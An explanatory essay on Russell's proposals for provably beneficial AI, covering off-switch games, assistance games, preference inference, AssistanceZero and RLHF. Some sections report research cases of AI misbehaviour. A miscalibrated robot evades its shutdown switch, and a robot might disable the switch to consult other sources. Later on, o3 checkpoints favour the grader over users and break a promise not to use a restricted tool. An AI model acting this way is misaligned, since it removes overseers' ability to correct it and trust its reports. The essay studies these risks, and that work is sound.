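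### What happens as the robot learns more?

Anderson also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own programming. Russell replied that he wanted the robot to learn more, and it would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". He said it would understand, for example, that books are biased evidence, because they are mostly about kings, princes and "elite white male people doing stuff".

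Learning reduces the robot's reason to defer. In Theorem 2, if the human is rational, the advantage of deferring shrinks towards zero as the variance does. If she is not, it can turn negative. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right thing, as when an assistant has correctly learned which hotels its owner likes and has no need to ask.

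The danger is that a robot becomes certain about what people want but is wrong. Milli and colleagues tested this by leaving some features the human cared about out of the robot's model. The robot then obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed too much but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

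*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker case. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which makes the robot calculate the two possible values of the risky action as 2 and 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it rates both possibilities above the safe action and being switched off, so nothing the human tells it changes what it does. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, it still takes the risky action. These cases alone lower the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases could add.

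Theorem 1 does not cover this robot, because the robot gives no probability to the action being harmful. Russell's second principle, that the robot should be uncertain, is therefore too weak as he stated it on stage, since the robot has to be uncertain about the right things and its designers have to know what those are.

Milli and colleagues suggested a check for faulty models, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model fails to account for the orders. Carey showed that this check can fail too. If the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its model will appear to fit the human's orders perfectly. After the trial period, it may take the bad action every time.

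A hardwired switch does better in Carey's example. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot still has an incentive to continue, and it will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey therefore recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, along with some incentive for the robot to keep it. Anderson's suggestion deserves more credit than the answer "Absolutely not" gave it, since a switch is most useful when the rest of the design has failed.

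Designers could instead try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but calculations in *The Off-Switch Game* show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it less sure than that strengthens its reason to defer but lowers its value to the human, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. It is also easy to make a robot too sure, because many machine learning systems produce a single best estimate with no measure of doubt. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 noisy choices, and found that the version that kept only a best estimate never deferred.

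### When the robot knows something the person does not

Even a perfectly rational human and a correctly designed robot may do best if the robot sometimes decides without consulting her. This doesn't happen in the original game, because the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives each side some information that the other lacks.

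Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Her AI assistant has code for the job, which works either on version 1.0 ("legacy" code) or on version 2.0 ("modern" code). She knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

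| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always defers. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth an average of −1, so she blocks it. On version 2.0, it is worth an average of 2, so she allows it. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, because it can do little harm, and to defer to her on modern code, which can crash the computer. When the assistant defers, she still blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. She is better off on average even though the assistant bypasses her half the time.

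An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which type of code it has. She could then make the right choice every time, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But they also found games in which giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send slightly longer messages, makes the assistant defer less under the best plan. This matters for machines far more capable than their users, because such machines could seldom explain everything they know.

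Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a plan that is best for her by definition can still be worrying. If she minds an assistant running code without her knowledge, for example, the model's payoffs don't include that.

### "Provably beneficial"

Russell told the audience, "You are provably better off with a machine that's designed in this way". This is true within the off-switch game. A rational human whose robot defers to her gets the higher of *U* and 0, so she never does worse than she would with the robot switched off. This holds even if the robot's beliefs are wildly inaccurate, as long as it gives some chance to the action being good and some to its being bad.

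That protection disappears once she can make mistakes. Whether the robot defers then depends on what it believed beforehand, and Neth points out that this brings back the problem the theorem was meant to avoid. The robot was made uncertain because nobody can write down human preferences correctly, and writing down the correct starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

The theorem also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the robot's payoff. In the signalling-game paper, Benavoli and colleagues showed that if asking reduces it even slightly, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Russell and his co-authors warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself. *The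 Veto Variable* (2026) raises this limitation again. The robot in the talk has many other sources, since Russell expected it to have read everything people have ever written.

Finally, the game has only one human. Russell's digital assistant could have asked its owner before delaying the secretary-general's plane, and he might well have said yes to save his anniversary dinner. Under the theorem, that would be a success, because only the owner's preferences count.

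## Learning from behaviour: Human Compatible and the assistance games built since

A robot that defers to people still needs some idea of what they want. Under Russell's third principle, it learns this mainly by watching what they choose. It treats behaviour such as the passport official's bribe-taking as evidence of motives, not as an example to copy.

Russell also imagined a man who sneaks down at night to raid the fridge. A robot that understood his motives might, "if appropriate", help him resist them.

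To judge whether it is appropriate, the robot has to know more than what the man did. He may wish he had more willpower, or he may enjoy a midnight snack and resent a robot that tries to stop him, and his raid on the fridge looks the same in both cases.

### Coffee or tea

Inverse reinforcement learning compares how well different preferences would explain a choice. Suppose a robot gives even odds that Alice prefers coffee to tea, and assumes that she picks her favourite 80% of the time. One morning she picks coffee. The probability that she prefers coffee is now

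(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she picks coffee again the next day, the same calculation starts from 0.8 and gives 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. After five coffees in a row, the robot is 99.9% sure.

But suppose Alice prefers tea, and takes coffee only because the coffee pot is nearer and she is half asleep. The robot sees the same five cups and is just as sure that she prefers coffee, but it is wrong, and more mornings will make it surer. It wrongly treats her lapses as independent, like rolls of a die, so that five in a row would be very unlikely. Real lapses have causes, and this one recurs because the pot is in the same place every day. A robot this confident also has almost no reason to ask her what she prefers.

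A better robot would swap the pots to test whether distance matters. If Alice then takes tea, the robot has learned that she takes whichever drink is nearer, but it still doesn't know which one she prefers.

### What watching cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation does not solve this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the robot can predict what the person will do in every situation, it can't work out the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner produces the same behaviour.

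Researchers often get around results of this kind by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. That does not help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that she values every action she takes and never makes a mistake. A third explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, is that her preferences are the opposite of what they seem and she reliably acts against them. It would imply that Lee Sedol wanted to lose at Go throughout his career but reliably chose moves that helped him win.

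The argument about simplicity is less formal than the rest, since how simple an explanation looks depends on the programming language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. They conclude that designers have to build in "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

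Russell had said something similar in the talk, eight months earlier. He said that to understand Lee's losing move, a machine has to "invert through a model of human cognition" that includes the limits on what people can compute. He expanded on those limits in a 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. In many problems, finding the best action would take billions of years of computation, so neither people nor machines can be perfectly rational. People cope by planning in layers. Someone writing a book is typing a character while also working on a word, a sentence, a paragraph and a chapter.

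A model of human thinking would stop the robot from misreading Lee, but that model has to come from something other than the behaviour it explains. Russell's slides from the same year, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, list "non-rational humans" as an extension of the basic theory, with connections to cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Psychologists know a lot about human error, but to call something an error, they first have to assume what their subjects were trying to do. In his reply, Russell therefore accepts the theorem and moves the assumptions into the psychology, where people can at least examine them.

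### Is there a utility function to find?

Even a good model of human error would not be enough if people have no consistent preferences behind their behaviour. Spizzirri (2026) makes this objection to assistance games in *The Specification Trap*, naming Russell and drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the utility function that the robot tries to estimate does not exist. Russell's robot is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

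Benavoli and colleagues proved that a person who has to choose between two things she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. Suppose Alice can't rank two job offers and picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Under the 80% assumption, the two choices cancel out, so the robot returns to even odds on which offer she prefers and keeps looking for a preference she doesn't have. Since a robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers error-prone, her indecision could also reduce her control over it. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the robot's model include pairs that a person can't rank.

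Russell defended utility to Carroll with an example about pizza. Someone who prefers sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage and plain to pineapple would pay for each swap and end up with the pizza they started with. This is a good argument against circular preferences but a weaker one against gaps in preferences, since someone who can't choose between two careers need not pay to switch back and forth between them.

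### What the book changed

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019 and restated the three principles. Benavoli and colleagues quote the new wording but use "robot" where the book has "machine".

| | TED talk (2017) | *Human Compatible* (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise the realisation of "human objectives, of human values" | Maximise the realisation of "human preferences" |
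| Uncertainty | The robot does not know what those values are | The machine is "initially uncertain" what those preferences are |
| Evidence | "Primarily by observation of human choices" | Human behaviour is the "ultimate source of information" |

In the book, Russell replaced "values" with "preferences", which removes a misunderstanding he had to correct on stage. Preferences there cover everything a person might care about, however far into the future.

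The new third principle is a larger claim than the old one because "ultimate" traces all evidence back to behaviour, whereas "primarily" left room for other kinds. Russell could say this because he defined behaviour broadly enough to include any choice between options, so telling a robot what you want counts too. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, since a robot needs assumptions to interpret a statement just as it does to interpret other behaviour. In his 2020 slides, Russell makes the more modest claim that behaviour "provides evidence of preferences".

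Russell also writes in the book that the machine should give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. This would help with Carey's faulty robot, which took a disastrous action because it had ruled out that the action could be bad. But a tiny probability gives the robot only a tiny reason to ask, and a small drawback to asking would outweigh it.

Russell added that the principles are guidance for developers, not code to put in the machine, and he called for tighter governance of AI. He kept the talk's central design, in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy people, and it has to find out how.

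### Why a person would teach

So far the robot has been a spectator, but Alice could make its job much easier if she knew it was watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Russell co-wrote, built this into a model now known as an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the human learns a parameter θ that fixes how good each outcome is for her. The robot does not, though both know how likely each value of θ is.
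2. At every step, both see the state of the world and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn that reward and the human has a reason to teach it.

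Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being observed acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is.

In their worked example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a sign that she prefers staples, probably by a lot, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

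They also ran simulations in which a robot watched someone steer across a map and then had to find the valuable places itself. An expert who went straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little about the rest of the map, while a simulated teacher who also visited the other good places taught it much more. Across 500 sets of preferences, the robot did better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert.

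Real people may not teach this well, or may not know that they should. Solving such games is also hard, because the robot has to plan for everything it might later learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. Teaching also appeared in its larger games. Even so, researchers spent most of the next decade on small grid worlds with a handful of possible goals.

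### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, moved to a much larger problem. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

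They first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. After a lot of tuning, the best version built about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but the assistant has to plan without being given the goal or the person's next actions. Its neural network therefore learns to predict both, and it plans with those predictions. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house.

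The assistant also practised with a simulated human, and this part of the experiment tests Russell's remark about human cognition. Simulated builders that only maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants that trained with these near-rational builders performed worst. The best assistants trained with simulated humans that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions.

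Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like commercial ones. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. In tests with a simulated human, only AssistanceZero made much difference:

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house the assistant built |
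|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house alone and with each of three helpers, without knowing which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that when a player corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others.

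This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and be useful before it is certain. It is weaker evidence about preferences in general. Unlike the man at the fridge, the players had a blueprint, so their goal was definite and did not change, and the researchers could count the correct blocks. The comparison also left out the full method that companies use to train chatbots, which Laidlaw and colleagues found hard to apply to the game.

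### A guarantee of 63%

AssistanceZero works well in tests but comes with no guarantee. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues provided one for a simpler game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Russell also co-authored the paper. In each round, the human has a preference that only she knows and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both learn the reward. They have no shared language at first, so they must work out over many rounds what each of her actions should mean.

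Their benchmark is the joint plan that two perfectly coordinated players would choose if they knew every preference in advance. The new algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e* of that plan's reward, or about 63%, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. If the benchmark plan would earn 0.9 a round, the pair will eventually average at least about 0.57.

The best plan is hard to find because there are so many. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10^20 joint plans. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the problem has diminishing returns. Each extra signal the assistant understands helps, but less so when it already understands many others. For problems like this, fast methods can always find an answer at least 63% as good as the best one.

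They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a share higher than 63% in every game, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe are too hard for them. The limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary game.

The guarantee holds only if the human follows a particular learning algorithm and the assistant sees the true reward after each round, which a real assistant could not do. The assistant's behaviour also must not influence the human's later preferences, so the guarantee does not cover one of Russell's main worries, that social media systems maximise clicks by making people more predictable.

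Another result from July 2026 shows how much depends on whether the robot expects the person to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the person puts a block at the side, a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats this as only slight evidence for A. If it was initially less than one-third sure of A, it will go on to build B, and nothing the person does can stop it.

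If a robot expects the person to be teaching it, it infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make the goal clear. The block at the side therefore means A, so the robot learns the goal from one move. This works only in games where each goal has an action that can single it out, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only on this simple task.

### How companies train language models

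Spizzirri writes that the industry has largely moved past assistance games. Companies first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also give it tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues criticise the use of ratings because an answer can fool the people who rate it, so training can reward successful deception. They also argue that because people usually rate one answer at a time, training does little to encourage the model to say when it is unsure what the user wants, or to ask. In an assistance game, the model would be scored on whether the user's goal was met, so asking a good question would improve its later score.

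There is now evidence that graded tasks can teach a model to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If a model tries to please its grader, the two copies should behave differently. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often, while their tendency to do what other authorities wanted changed comparatively little.

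*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test in which a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend was weaker in some tests, and OpenAI never released these versions.

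This is uncomfortably close to Russell's third principle, except that the preferences the model estimates and acts on are the grader's.

Assistance games avoid this problem in theory, because the robot's reward is the human's own. In a real training run, somebody still has to calculate that reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a method for language models in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks to it, and another model judges whether the assistant completed the task. They expect less deception, because the judge is given the task and misleading the user would not be enough to mislead the judge. For code, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, which would give the assistant an incentive to look for bugs. But the judge is also a grader, and an assistant could learn to satisfy it instead of the user.
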